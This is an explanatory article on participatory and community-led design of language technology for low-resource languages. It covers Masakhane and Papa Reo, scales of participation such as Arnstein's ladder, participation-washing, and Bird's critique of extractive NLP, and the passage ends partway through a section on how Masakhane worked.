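# Participatory design in language technology: Masakhane, Papa Reo and building with speakers

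## Languages without technology, and the origins of participatory design

Participatory design in language technology means building translators, transcribers and chatbots together with the people who speak the language, and giving them a share in the decisions. Natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds computer systems for processing text and speech, serves only a small part of the world's 7,000 or so languages well. Some speakers of the other languages have begun to build their own tools. A project is community-led when members of the language community start, direct and govern it, rather than only working for it or supplying its data.

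The two examples mentioned most often are Masakhane and Papa Reo. Masakhane is a network of researchers working on African languages. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020), written on behalf of the whole network, reports over 400 participants from at least 20 countries. Papa Reo is a platform for language tools run by Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes how Māori speakers recorded and annotated hundreds of hours of te reo Māori, the Māori language, and then kept the recordings from outside companies.

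### How the systems learn

Modern translation systems learn from examples rather than following hand-written rules. Developers train a program on a parallel corpus, a collection of sentences paired with their translations. The program contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, initially random. It reads a source sentence, predicts the translation one piece at a time, and compares each prediction with what the human translator wrote. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the human translation more probable. In symbols, for a source sentence x with translation y₁ … y_T, training lowers the sum over t of −log p(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}). After training on enough pairs, the program can translate sentences that were not in the corpus.

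Automatic speech recognition (ASR), software that turns speech into text, learns in much the same way, from recordings paired with transcripts. Someone has to type the transcripts, and transcribing an hour of speech takes far longer than an hour.

One way to get by with fewer pairs is to train one large model on many languages at once and then fine-tune it, meaning train it further on a smaller set for one language or task. Nekoto and colleagues note that multilingual training often beats training on a single language pair, especially where data is scarce. They also note that, because most paired data has English on one side, the same system can differ widely in quality between translating into English and translating out of it. Even with a multilingual model, the developer still needs some text or speech in the language itself and somebody who can judge the output.

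### How developers score them

To test a system, developers run it on examples that they held back from training. For speech recognition the standard measure is word error rate (WER):

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the correct transcript

Suppose a speaker says "the boat will leave the harbour at noon" and the software writes "the goat will leave harbour at about noon". The software has replaced "boat" with "goat" (one substitution), dropped the second "the" (one deletion) and added "about" (one insertion). The correct transcript has eight words, so the word error rate (WER) is (1 + 1 + 1) / 8, or 37.5%. Lower is better, and a system that adds enough words can score above 100%. The formula weights all three errors equally, though most readers would mind the missing "the" less than the wrong noun. Comparing WER between languages is even less reliable. In a language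 where one long word can express what English says in a clause, a single misheard sound makes the whole word count as an error, which raises the rate.

Machine translation is usually scored with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100, with higher scores being better. BLEU measures how many of the machine's words, and sequences of two, three and four words, also appear in a human reference translation, and it penalizes output that is too short. A good translation that uses different words from the reference therefore loses points. In 2020 Nekoto and colleagues could not say how well BLEU reflected translation quality for languages with little data, because hardly anyone had checked it against human judgement.

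Post-editing is one such check. A person who knows both languages corrects the machine's output by hand, and the amount of correction, relative to the length of the text, measures how bad the output was. This takes time, money and speakers, and a lot of research on smaller languages has gone ahead without speakers. Nekoto and colleagues criticise Guzmán and colleagues' 2019 test sets for Nepali, Sinhala, Khmer and Pashto on these grounds, saying that the people who selected the data and judged the results did not understand the languages.

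### Why most languages have too few examples

Developers collect most of their training text from the web, so a language with a large online presence starts with an advantage. According to *Structural Silence* (2026), more data produces better models, which attract the users and research money that fund further development. Nekoto and colleagues describe the same loop as a "virtuous cycle" for pairs like English and French, in which translation systems lead to more translated content, which improves the systems.

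A lack of technology also limits how much text a language has online. Without a suitable keyboard, people write less in their language. Fewer readers then look for text in that language, which gives writers less reason to produce it. The parallel text that does exist can cover a narrow range of subjects. JW300, a widely used corpus for African languages, consists of material translated for missionary purposes. A system trained on it may translate sermons well but clinic leaflets badly.

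NLP researchers call a language low-resource when it has little digital text, speech data or software, however many people speak it. Nekoto and colleagues argue that this shortage is a social problem. They point to governments that jailed writers for publishing in their own languages, and to universities that few people from poorer societies reach. Fewer books and fewer doctoral students mean less data and fewer people to work on it. If they are right, supplying a dataset from outside leaves the causes of the shortage in place.

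Nigatu, Tonja and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno’s Paradox of ‘Low-Resource’ Languages*, checked what researchers actually mean by the term. They read 150 papers on low-resource languages from 2017 to 2023 and found four ingredients in the definitions:

- social and political conditions, such as poverty or exclusion from schools and media
- people and access, meaning speakers, linguists, NLP researchers and digital devices
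- things already made, meaning data, grammars and software
- agency, or how much say the community has in what gets built

Data was the most common criterion, but it is a poor guide to the others. Cherokee and Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland, are in the same data class. Cherokee has better digital support, though it has about 2,000 speakers and Kalaallisut has about 50,000.

One case in their review shows why agency belongs on the list. Researchers working on Kanien'kéha, the Mohawk language, had 24 hours of recordings. Community members told them that it would be wrong to use the voices of speakers who had died, which reduced the usable corpus to about three and a half hours. Measured by data, the language had become lower-resource, but by the community's standards the project had done the right thing. Nigatu and colleagues acknowledge that such a broad definition makes it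 hard to tell when a language has stopped being low-resource.

### The size of the gap, then and now

Wikipedia is one of the main sources of free text for training. In May 2020, Nekoto and colleagues compared the size of several editions with the number of people who speak each language. English had one article for about every 200 speakers, while Zulu had one for every 12,500. Those figures are now out of date, so the table also gives the counts for December 2026.

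| Language | Speakers (2020) | Articles, May 2020 | Articles, December 2026 | Active users, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,268.1 million | 6,087,118 | 7,274,229 | 252,465 |
| Kiswahili | 98.3 million | 59,038 | 140,354 | 220 |
| Yoruba | 39.8 million | 32,572 | 41,392 | 69 |
| Zulu | 27.8 million | 2,219 | 13,118 | 43 |
| Igbo | 27.0 million | 1,487 | 49,348 | 85 |
| Shona | 9.0 million | 5,505 | 11,965 | 25 |
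| Fon | 2.2 million | 0 | 5,654 | 17 |

The Igbo Wikipedia has grown to 33 times its former size, but article counts have become a bad measure of how much people write. The edition in Waray, a Philippine language with about 3.6 million speakers, has more than 1.2 million articles and fewer than a hundred active users, because bots produced most of it. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) opens with Kenneth Wehr, who took over the Greenlandic edition and began by deleting almost all of it. Volunteers on four African-language editions told the magazine that between 40% and 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. Models trained on such pages learn the translation systems' mistakes.

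Researchers were as unevenly distributed as text. Nekoto and colleagues cite a count of author affiliations at the five major NLP conferences of 2018, in which 5 out of 2,695, or under 0.2%, were African. Africa has more than 2,000 living languages. The count is eight years old and predates most of Masakhane's work, so it describes the conditions in which the network began and should not be taken as a current figure. But in 2022, *Geographic Citation Gaps in NLP Research* (Rungta, Singh and colleagues) still called it common knowledge that the top venues published very few papers from Africa and South America.

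*Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) gives the best current picture. It counts the models for each of 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models and datasets, using archived copies of the site from 2020 onwards. English gained up to 50,000 models in a year, while languages at the bottom of the ranking, such as Kuanyama in Namibia and Angola or Wolaytta in Ethiopia, gained about four. The gap widened over the period, even as more languages gained at least one model.

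Among languages with at least one model, speaker numbers account for only about 30% of the variation in model counts (on a logarithmic scale). Breton, with around 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, which by this study's estimate has 31 million. Nigerian Pidgin has some 85 million speakers and ten models. State backing seems to matter a great deal, since nearly all of the 116 top-ranked languages are official languages of states or international bodies. National wealth alone does not ensure that a country's languages have models. In Nigeria, 14.7% of languages have at least one, compared with 14% in the United States and 6.8% in Australia.

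Another strong predictor is whether a Bible translation exists. A Bible is a ready-made parallel corpus, since the same verses exist in hundreds of other languages. A translation may also indicate other things, such as a settled spelling, so the correlation does not prove that the text itself made the difference.

Occhini and colleagues explain the limits of counting models. A model's presence on the site shows that somebody made an effort, but not that the model works. English's lead in practice must also be smaller than 50,000 to four, since each additional English model adds almost nothing. So they also searched NLP papers for benchmarks, the shared tests researchers use to compare systems. By about the 196th language in the ranking, the chance of finding even one had dropped below half. Their search was deliberately strict and will have missed some, but most of the world's languages probably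 still have no public test that would show whether a model is any good.

Occhini and colleagues also looked for languages that developers could serve soon but mostly do not. They found 597, largely in Africa and Asia, that have fewer than three models or tools but do have the data or other foundations to support more. They caution that a high readiness score shows only that building is feasible, and that developers can learn whether speakers want the technology only by engaging with them directly.

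### From the trade unions to the product team

Participatory design began in the 1970s and 1980s, when employers were bringing in new technology and Scandinavian researchers joined with trade unions to give workers some power to shape the tools they would have to use. *Guiding Principles for Participatory Design-inspired Natural Language Processing* (Caselli, Cibin and colleagues, 2021) describes participatory design as an "offensive strategy" of the union movement in pursuit of industrial democracy.

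Birhane and colleagues describe one strand of participatory design, the Collective Resource Approach, in which researchers and unions shared what they knew about a new technology so that workers no longer depended on management's account of it. The unions could then bargain over its introduction from a stronger position and look for versions that would suit both sides. Design skills mattered because they helped in bargaining over pay and the division of tasks. A British school of the same period, the socio-technical systems approach, put more weight on workers' physical and mental well-being and sought to manage staff, machines and surroundings as one system.

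American companies that made office technology took up the method in the same decades for a different reason, which was that products got better and took less time and money to develop when future users helped design them. Customers benefited somewhat, but the participants did not have to, and Birhane and colleagues think it very unlikely that taking part gave them any power. Their history is brief and relies heavily on one earlier account, by Peter Asaro in 2000, though Caselli and colleagues agree with it about the method's union origins.

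The same workshop can serve either purpose, and an outsider watching it might not be able to tell which. The two differ in what happens when participants object. Critics now use the term "participation-washing" when an organisation calls a project participatory but gave the participants no real influence over it. An older precedent, particularly relevant to African languages, dates from the 1920s, when British colonial administrators ruled through local chiefs and customs and cited this participation as proof of their legitimacy.

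AI researchers came late to participatory design, and at first they mostly wanted people's labour. To build ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled pictures, researchers used more than 49,000 online workers in 167 countries, who checked images but had no part in deciding what the collection was for. The equivalent in language technology is an extractive project, which takes text, recordings or knowledge from speakers while others get the control and the benefit.

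In April 2021 Caselli and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP papers, for the word "community". They checked the 100 results by hand and found nine papers that involved some engagement with a community of speakers. The community did not take an active part in designing the technology in any of the nine. The search was crude, and the nine papers do not include Nekoto and colleagues' account of Masakhane, which had appeared in the archive in 2020.

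## Theories of participation: building with speakers and building for them

Researchers may call a project "participatory" whether speakers of the language answer a questionnaire or run the project themselves. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) names Masakhane and Papa Reo as alternatives to the usual practice, and urges researchers to develop technology with Indigenous communities rather than for them. This distinction is useful only if a project can fail to qualify as developed with a community. Researchers have proposed several scales for measuring participation, and the best known comes from an argument about American cities in the 1960s.

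### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor neighbourhoods. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) equated participation with power. In her view, residents participate to the extent that they help decide on goals, budgets and contracts. She arranged levels of participation on eight rungs, in three groups.

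| Rung | What happens | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Residents manage the programme | Citizen power |
| 7. Delegated power | Residents hold most of the deciding seats | Citizen power |
| 6. Partnership | Residents negotiate with officials and trade concessions | Citizen power |
| 5. Placation | Residents advise, and officials keep the right to decide | Tokenism |
| 4. Consultation | Officials ask for opinions but do not have to use them | Tokenism |
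| 3. Informing | Officials tell residents what will happen | Tokenism |
| 2. Therapy | Officials try to cure residents of their supposed failings | Non-participation |
| 1. Manipulation | Residents sit on committees that approve finished plans | Non-participation |

Arnstein ranks consultation low partly because people can only ask for what they know is on offer. Repeated surveys found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most of the women did not know what else the money could buy. Arnstein suspected that they would have put playgrounds lower on their lists if they had known that free health insurance was possible. A survey asking speakers whether they would like a translation app has the same weakness if nobody tells them that the budget could pay for a teacher.

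Still, consultation sometimes changes a plan. In Denver, planners assumed that residents who paid high prices in local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and were often the only people nearby who did. The two sides agreed to drop the lessons and set up credit institutions. This counts as consultation, despite the good outcome, because the residents had no guarantee that the planners would listen.

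Arnstein acknowledged the ladder's limits. Neither residents nor officials form a single bloc, a realistic version might need 150 rungs, and some practices can occur on any rung. In her example, officials can hire poor people for their skills and insight, or to keep them quiet.

### Two newer scales

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) compares nine traditions of participation, including participatory design, public deliberation and the mathematics of combining people's preferences. From these it derives four modes of participation: consult, include, collaborate and own. The modes apply to each aspect of a project separately, so one project can consult people on some matters and collaborate with them on others.

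| | Consult | Include | Collaborate | Own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why involve people? | To make the system nicer to use | To fit it to their preferences and values | To deliberate about its features | To shape its scope and purpose |
| What can they influence? | The user interface | The datasets | The overall design | Whether and why to build it |
| Who takes part? | People the team picks for one-off feedback | People the team picks for their expertise | People the community picks, who help with design | People the community picks, who are central throughout |
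| How? | Questionnaires and interviews | Group discussions | Continuing joint prototyping and decisions | They help decide how participation itself will work |

Delgado and colleagues offer this as a description. They say outright that ownership does not have to be the goal of every participatory project.

Olewale, Merx and Vylomova (2026), in *Vavanagi*, propose a scale for language projects in particular, which they developed alongside a project on Hula, a language of Papua New Guinea. It rests on four questions:

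- Who starts the project?
- Who shapes its goals and methods?
- Who leads the daily work?
- Who owns and controls the data?

From the answers they derive five levels:

1. *Community consulted.* Outsiders ask community members for their views, perhaps before the launch, and do the daily work themselves.
2. *Community engaged, externally led.* Members contribute data or feedback, while outsiders plan and control the project.
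3. *Community-led operations, externally designed.* Members lead the daily work on a design that came mainly from outside.
4. *Community-led with co-shaped design.* Outsiders start the project, but the community's priorities substantially change its goals, methods and outputs.
5. *Fully community-initiated and governed.* The community starts the project, makes the decisions, does the work and governs the data.

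A single number makes sense if the four answers move together, and Olewale and colleagues think they usually do, because outsiders who start a project tend to keep control of its design. But the answers don't always move together in their own ratings of seven projects. Community members lead the daily work in the Meher project, at level 3, but share that leadership with outsiders in the Tsuut'ina project, at level 4. Outsiders are supposed to start level 4 projects, yet two of the three, on Ladin and Nafsan, were started jointly. The four answers are more informative than the level, so a reader assessing a project should ask for each one. Olewale and colleagues rated the Hula project themselves and gave it the only 5.

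### Language as data, language as people

Scales like these help classify a project. Caselli and colleagues wrote for the people carrying one out, asking them to move from "language as data" to "language as people". Researchers who see language as data treat text and recordings as raw material, and stop thinking about the source once they have enough. Seeing language as people means remembering that somebody produced every sentence in a particular place and for a reason, and may care what happens to it.

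They illustrate the difference with an invented researcher, Mario, who helps a village of about 600 people near the Black Sea in Romania to run a radio station. The broadcasting licence requires programmes around the clock, which is more than the volunteers can produce. Mario uses GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, to write scripts, without asking whose language it was trained on. The model cannot handle the villagers' Ukrainian dialect, and its scripts contain prejudices against the villagers.

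Their nine principles, in condensed form, are:

1. Participatory design involves both consensus and conflict, and researchers and community learn from each other.
2. Design is disordered and unfinished. People imagine using a tool before it exists, and keep altering it after delivery.
3. A community is often not fixed in advance and may take shape during the project.
4. Data and communities belong together, so speakers should have a part in the various stages of development.
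5. Involving a community is different from scraping its text. Researchers owe it respect, fairness, something in return and a clear account of how they will use the data.
6. Design never stops, and developers should plan from the outset for communities to adapt the tool.
7. Text is a means. A system's output should meet people's needs rather than imitate the way they write or talk.
8. Only a thin line separates consent from intrusion. Researchers should presume neither expertise nor ignorance about technology, and must accept a refusal.
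9. Researchers have to reconcile their own aims with funders' demands and local politics.

Accepting refusal has the largest practical consequences, because it lets speakers stop a project before it begins or halfway through. Caselli and colleagues connect it to plain explanation, since people confused by researchers' jargon cannot give real consent. They base the principles on their own experience, mostly in Europe, and on two fictional scenarios. The principles are considered advice, and nobody has shown that projects following them turn out better.

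### A working test

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, divide participation into work, consultation and justice. They count unacknowledged data work and short-term consultation as "designing for". "Designing with" they associate with justice, meaning long partnerships based on mutual benefit. But a partnership can be long and friendly while one side makes all the decisions, so the length of the relationship cannot be the whole answer. The other schemes suggest what to add:

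A project builds with speakers rather than for them if they can refuse it, change its purpose and design, and control how their data is used, and if the people who exercise these powers answer to other speakers.

The power to refuse comes from Caselli and colleagues, and also appears under "own" in Delgado and colleagues' scheme. Purpose, design and data come from both newer scales. Answering to other speakers comes from Arnstein, who classed it as placation when officials put a few hand-picked poor people on a board, where they answered to no constituency and had too few votes to win.

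Speakers do not need to hold these powers alone. A partnership in which each side can block the other is enough. The best evidence that speakers hold such power is a case where they objected and something changed, as happened with the Kanien'kéha recordings.

A project can fail the test and still produce good software. Many English speakers use speech recognisers every day, though they had no say in the design. But they can choose between products, and no single recording of English matters much. Speakers of a small language may get only one tool, trained on the voices of people they know. Caselli and colleagues note that all information is sensitive in a small group.

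Passing doesn't guarantee that anyone benefits, either. A community could control every decision and still end up with a tool that nobody uses, so benefit needs separate evidence. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) says participation is no panacea and argues that research must tangibly benefit the communities involved, especially people without power.

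### Four hard cases

A company that pays native speakers to label data is building for them, whatever the rate of pay. A labeller who dislikes the project can resign, but the company will hire somebody else, so the freedom to leave doesn't give speakers the power to refuse the project. Olewale and colleagues would presumably put this at level 2. Pay still matters, because an unpaid contributor with no say is worse off than a paid labeller with none. Sloane and colleagues want companies to recognise participation as work, with consent, a way to opt out and compensation. Much of the data work they describe is unpaid, such as classifying photographs to get past a website's security check. The company would be building with speakers if it signed a contract with a speakers' organisation that could veto the design and the uses of the data.

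Volunteers with university training build tools for their own languages. They start and run the projects themselves and need no outsider's permission, so they do well on all four of Olewale and colleagues' questions. But they may have little in common with a farmer who speaks the same language and has never used a laptop. Delgado and colleagues describe AI teams that used colleagues from a certain background as stand-ins for everyone who shared it. One interviewee did this while admitting that technology workers are "strange in different ways". Birhane and colleagues observe that open invitations typically miss the worst-off, who may read poorly, lack time or be outside the right networks.

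A network builds with the speakers who join it, and possibly for everyone else. To count fully as building with speakers, it would need a way for other speakers to object and a record of what it changed when they did. Masakhane partly fits this description, though its translation project had no entry requirements.

A project in which elders invite an outside linguist still looks like building with speakers. *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (Bird, 2020) favours arrangements in which outsiders support a programme the community has already chosen, instead of designing a project around their own expertise. The five-level scale has no obvious place for a project that the community starts and an outsider runs day to day, which is another reason to treat the four questions separately.

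The linguist could still fail the test by publishing the recordings without asking. A harder problem arises if the elders speak only for themselves. In *COACT*, a guide to building language technology with communities, Petti, Claus and colleagues list elders and religious leaders among the gatekeepers a project must deal with. They warn that researchers who struggle to reach marginalised people often end up working with intermediaries.

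If a community wants no technology, a researcher who asks, accepts that answer and leaves has met the standard for participation. At an Australian meeting on digital tools for Indigenous languages, Callum Clayton-Dixon, a 23-year-old Anaiwan man, argued that people revive a language by reconnecting with each other and with their country, and that an app cannot do this. Bird reports that people in the audience applauded and endorsed his argument. Birhane and colleagues regard collective refusal as itself a form of participation.

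A refusal is difficult to enforce. A developer elsewhere can train a model on text that is already online, and a speaker who does want a translator can ask a company for one. The test requires the researcher to stop, but it doesn't settle whether one part of a community may refuse on behalf of another.

### How often speakers get to decide

Published projects seldom reach the upper levels of any of these scales. Caselli and colleagues found no paper in their search that did, and the few that engaged with speakers at all dealt with endangered languages.

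Delgado and colleagues studied 80 papers whose authors reported using participatory methods to design an AI system. The systems ranged from social robots to tools for healthcare and welfare, so the results describe AI in general.

| What the project did | Papers |
|---|---|
| Aimed to improve the user experience | 80 of 80 |
| Let its leaders choose the participants | 74 of 80 |
| Met the same participants more than once | 18 of 80 |
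| Involved participants in order to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 of 80 |
| Took their input on the model itself, such as its features or decision thresholds | 8 of 80 |
| Involved community members throughout | 3 of 80 |
| Let participants rule out AI | 0 of 80 |

The zero may partly reflect how Delgado and colleagues chose their papers. They only collected papers that described the design of an AI system, so a team whose participants had talked it out of building one would not have appeared. The other numbers are harder to excuse. In interviews with 12 of the researchers, Delgado and colleagues heard about short deadlines, management targets and grants that might run out. One interviewee admitted, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours".

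Lepp, Shterionov and colleagues published a newer count, of papers on machine translation of sign languages, in *Co-creation for Sign Language Processing and Machine Translation* (2025). They rated 111 papers from two recent technical reviews on a six-level scale. At level −1, "denigration", hearing researchers decide without signers, sometimes against their interests. At level 2 they take signers' opinions seriously but keep the final decision. At level 3 researchers and signers make most decisions together, and at level 4 they form one team. Lepp and colleagues put 83 papers at level −1, 13 at level 0, 13 at level 1, two at level 2 and none at level 3 or 4. In one of the lowest-rated studies, eleven hearing people learned some American Sign Language signs in a three-hour tutorial, and the researchers then recorded them to develop and test their method.

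"Denigration" is a harsh label for most of the 83 papers at the bottom level, because 79 of them had no direct impact on signers. A paper comparing two algorithms, for example, does not denigrate anyone. But even if all 79 moved up a level or two, levels 3 and 4 would remain empty.

Later reviews give little sign of general improvement. *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?* (2025) reviews research on counterspeech (replies that challenge online hate) and finds that researchers now involve the affected groups less than they used to. Petti and colleagues, who mainly review work from 2020 to 2025, repeat an earlier judgement that most participatory AI projects inform or consult people without sharing control.

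All of these figures come from academic papers. A community that builds a tool for itself has no particular reason to write a paper about it, so the counts must miss some community-led work, and nobody knows how much.

### Participation-washing and co-optation

Sloane and colleagues applied the term "participation-washing" to machine learning, drawing on many precedents from other fields. Development agencies manufactured local consent, companies invited customers to "co-creation" sessions to extract product ideas, and city planners held workshops only to meet permit requirements. Sloane and colleagues also give an economic reason to expect more participation-washing. Companies want products that "scale", spreading to new places without costs rising in proportion, but participation has to start again with new people in each place, which costs money every time. A company may therefore consult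 users while developing a product and stop once the product begins to spread.

Researchers sometimes reply that a little participation is better than none. Several of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees said this, and the Denver case gives the view some support. Delgado and colleagues disagree, arguing that token participation can use up people's time, strengthen whoever already dominates the group, and replace a process that would have given participants real influence.

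Publishing the answers to Olewale and colleagues' four questions would make empty claims easier to catch. It would also give companies new terms for making such claims, since nothing stops a company from rating itself level 4. The participants, or someone else without a stake in the rating, would have to confirm the answers. Sloane and colleagues propose a searchable database of failed designs, including failures of participation, which would help for the same reason.

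Co-optation can happen even when the participation was real. Birhane and colleagues use Masakhane as their example. Speakers may run a project on their own terms and share the results openly, and a company with more computing power may then use the data to improve its products. The company profits and may become the accepted authority on the language, while the volunteers get little. Speakers can guard against this by controlling the data, as the Māori project did when it refused to share its recordings. But restrictions that keep out a company can also keep out a student who would have built something useful.

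### Bird's case against capturing languages

In his 2020 paper, Steven Bird argues that technologists treat Indigenous knowledge as a commodity to collect, refine and process elsewhere. This criticism is more basic than a complaint about bad consultation. Bird spent decades building technology for endangered languages, and he includes his own earlier work in the criticism.

Bird's main example is the "zero resource scenario", in which engineers pretend that nothing is known about a language and try to work out its structure from recordings alone. One speech scientist asked a linguist for recordings with translations, but had no use for the linguist's transcriptions, dictionary or list of sounds, or for the speakers. Bird calls the premise false because linguists have by now identified and classified every language, so a word list always exists, and there are usually people to ask. Pretending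 otherwise, he argues, pushes aside the local authorities on the language. He adds that languages often decline because governments and settlers oppressed their speakers, and that no dataset can repair this harm. After 25 years of language documentation, he finds little evidence that it has played a significant part in saving languages.

In *Must NLP be Extractive?*, Bird (2024) distinguishes about 500 institutional languages, which have standard spelling and formal education, from about 6,500 oral ones. Speakers of the oral languages use a contact language, such as a regional form of English, to deal with the outside world. Bird therefore argues that translation and speech recognition should aim at the contact languages, and that the oral languages need a different approach.

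Bird tried one such approach in Kabulwarnamyo, an Aboriginal settlement of about 50 people in northern Australia. Eight residents took him on the same walk and explained in Kunwinjku what they saw at 18 stops, which produced an hour and 41 minutes of audio. The recordings make full sense only where they were made, so a learner has to go there and talk to people. Residents had tended to stay away from his earlier language work, but this time everyone was keen to take part. The idea is attractive, but the evidence for it is thin, since Bird both designed the approach and judged it, and a local family had adopted him.

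Other Indigenous technologists have wanted the standard tools. In a 2020 talk, *Indigenous ASR*, Keoni Mahelona and Peter-Lucas Jones of Te Hiku Media described building a speech recogniser for te reo Māori, which they use to transcribe archives of native speakers. Bird could easily accept this example, because self-determination is central to his 2020 paper, which also quotes the linguist Leanne Hinton on how different revitalisation is for small groups than for Māori or Hawaiian. The Hula project is more awkward for him, because Hula has only about 10,000 speakers, yet people who speak it want their own translator.

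He gives strong evidence against assuming that every community needs the usual tools, but he does not show that translation and speech recognition are the wrong aim for 6,500 languages. By his own principles, the speakers should decide that.

### Who speaks for a divided community?

Every scheme above relies on the word "community", but few communities agree on everything. Caselli and colleagues define a community as people with dense social ties and at least one thing in common, such as a place, an interest or a position in society. This definition works well for a village but poorly for a language with 30 million speakers, because most of them will never meet.

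Divisions among speakers affect technical choices. When an African scholar suggested to Bird that an app could translate between a woman in Switzerland and her Yoruba-speaking grandmother, Bird asked which of more than 20 dialects it would use. Developers also usually want one spelling for each word. But after Kunwinjku acquired a standard spelling, some speakers lost confidence in writing because they knew a correct way existed and they had not learned it. A committee of confident writers might never hear of this problem. Birhane and colleagues warn that talk of "community" can hide such differences in power.

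Requiring a community member on every research team does not solve this. Cooper, Horne and colleagues (2022) reviewed 47 papers in *A Systematic Review and Thematic Analysis of Community-Collaborative Approaches to Computing Research*. They argue that strictly requiring each paper to have an author from the community could make that person a token and pressure people to disclose a disability or another identity they would rather keep private.

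Political theory offers better methods, though each has a drawback. Delgado and colleagues describe deliberation among a randomly chosen group, which can reflect the range of opinion in a population, but most languages have no list of speakers to draw from. Elected or traditional bodies already exist in many places and can answer to their members, but they may favour the people who dominate them. A project can at least report who decided and who was missing, and avoid presenting a majority's answer as everybody's. Where dialect groups disagree about sharing recordings, it can also let each group decide about its own, which a vote of the whole community would not allow.

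### Why researchers find the schemes hard to apply

Wilson, Howcroft and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory Design for Positive Impact*, rated three of their own Scottish projects with Delgado and colleagues' modes and Caselli and colleagues' principles. (They give the number of papers in Delgado and colleagues' review as 59, but the review itself has 80.)

In the first project, pairs of Gaelic speakers played museum guide and visitor in typed conversations, to provide material for a future chatbot. The project counted as a mixture of "consult" and "include". A Gaelic-speaking ethnologist on the team helped to shape the task and had more influence than the recruited speakers.

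A second project planned a careers chatbot for young people. A panel of 23 staff from the national skills agency answered rounds of anonymous questionnaires, each building on the last, until they agreed on what the chatbot should do. Wilson and colleagues rated this "own" for both its goal and its design. The method fitted none of the modes, because questionnaires normally count as consultation but here they settled the decision. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that the young people who would use the chatbot did not share in this ownership. A project can therefore reach the top of the scale by defining its stakeholders as the professionals. This project does worse on the working test, because careers staff are not accountable to teenagers.

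The third project worked with charities on a scheme for classifying online abuse of women. At first the researchers met only the heads of the charities, and junior staff joined later. The charities were short of money and often had to postpone or cancel meetings, so some sessions felt more like consultation than the collaboration the team had planned. After two years the team had no finished dataset, but it had categories based on what the charities needed, whereas earlier researchers had relied on their own specifications.

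Wilson and colleagues still found both schemes useful, and recommend them as planning aids rather than templates. They were judging their own work at well-funded institutions in a rich country, so other teams may face worse obstacles. Their most telling difficulty was that a community might refuse to take part. Funders expect a detailed plan long before researchers have worked with the community, so a plan that depends on its agreement is risky to submit. They write that planning no engagement at all is easier. They advise talking to the community, even informally, before settling the research aims, and asking for flexible timelines with funding to match.

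## Masakhane: a case report from African machine translation

Masakhane came out of the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning school. In *A Focus on Machine Translation for African Languages*, Abbott and Martinus trace their work to the Indaba of September 2018. Weekly reading sessions followed, then a workshop paper that December and benchmarks for southern African languages in June 2019. They repeatedly ran into the same obstacles: many African languages build long words out of many parts, data was scarce, earlier research was hard to find or reproduce, and there were no shared tests.

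The network dates from the 2019 Indaba, in Kenya. Herman Kamper, a speech researcher, told Daily Maverick that the people there came from all over Africa, spoke different languages, and decided to build translation systems for as many languages as they could. By November about 60 people had contributed, according to VentureBeat's *The Masakhane project wants machine translation and AI to transform Africa*. The article credits Jade Abbott and Laura Martinus with creating the project and translates its isiZulu name as "We build together". *Masakhane* (Orife, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2020) reports 144 participants the following February and lists three aims for the network: to build a community of African NLP researchers, to produce datasets and tools, and to find ways of working remotely that groups elsewhere could copy.

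### How the network worked

Nobody needed a degree to join, because few people in sub-Saharan Africa get the chance to go to university. Members met by video every week and used Slack, a messaging service, in between. They voted on the agendas and published their notes so people who missed a few meetings could still follow the work. Researchers from outside Africa could join too, and many acted as mentors.

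Members had no fixed roles. Nekoto and colleagues (2020) describe a hypothetical member who joins because they want school materials in their own language, learns from the tutorials and a mentor, and eventually trains models. Radiya-Dixit and Bogen (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric AI*, compare eight language research groups and single out Masakhane for this flexibility. But their example, a translator who becomes a junior technologist, closely follows the 2020 hypothetical, so it adds little independent evidence. More than ten participants went on to publish workshop papers about problems in particular languages, which is better evidence.

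Newcomers trained their first model in a notebook, a web page that combines instructions with code the reader can run. It ran on Google Colab, where people can use a graphics processor for free for a limited number of hours. The notebook linked to JW300, the corpus of Jehovah's Witness texts, which pairs English with 101 African languages. Newcomers chose a language, and the code prepared the data, trained a model and scored it. They then submitted the result through GitHub, a code-sharing site, so that other people could see who had made it and get in touch.

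Masakhane's members had learned about JW300 at an international conference. Abbott told VentureBeat that they had been looking at datasets of around 20,000 sentence pairs, and that JW300 had a million for the same language. JW300 shaped all of the network's work in its first year, in both good and bad ways.

The organisers also chose test sentences whose English text occurs in JW300 for most of the languages, and kept those sentences out of the training data for every language pair, a precaution beginners often miss. Otherwise, a model trained first on Zulu and then on Xhosa, a related language, could already have seen the English half of the Xhosa test pairs in its Zulu data. But sentences that appear in most of the languages tend to be common ones, so the test leans towards stock phrases.

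Two of the network's 2020 papers list ∀, the logical symbol for "for all", as first author to represent the whole community. Orife and colleagues put the remaining names in random order, "in rebellion against the status attributed to author order". The papers on the network's later datasets again list a named person first.

It is less clear how much power the votes gave people. Birhane and colleagues credit the project with creating forums where members could object to a plan or veto it, but Nekoto and colleagues do not describe anyone doing either. Members certainly controlled one important choice, since the people who trained the models decided which languages to work on.

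### Who has to be involved in translation

Nekoto and colleagues base their argument for participation on a model of how a translation system gets made. The model has five working roles, plus the stakeholders, who are everyone the system affects. Stakeholders create the demand for translation, and they need electricity and a device to benefit from it.

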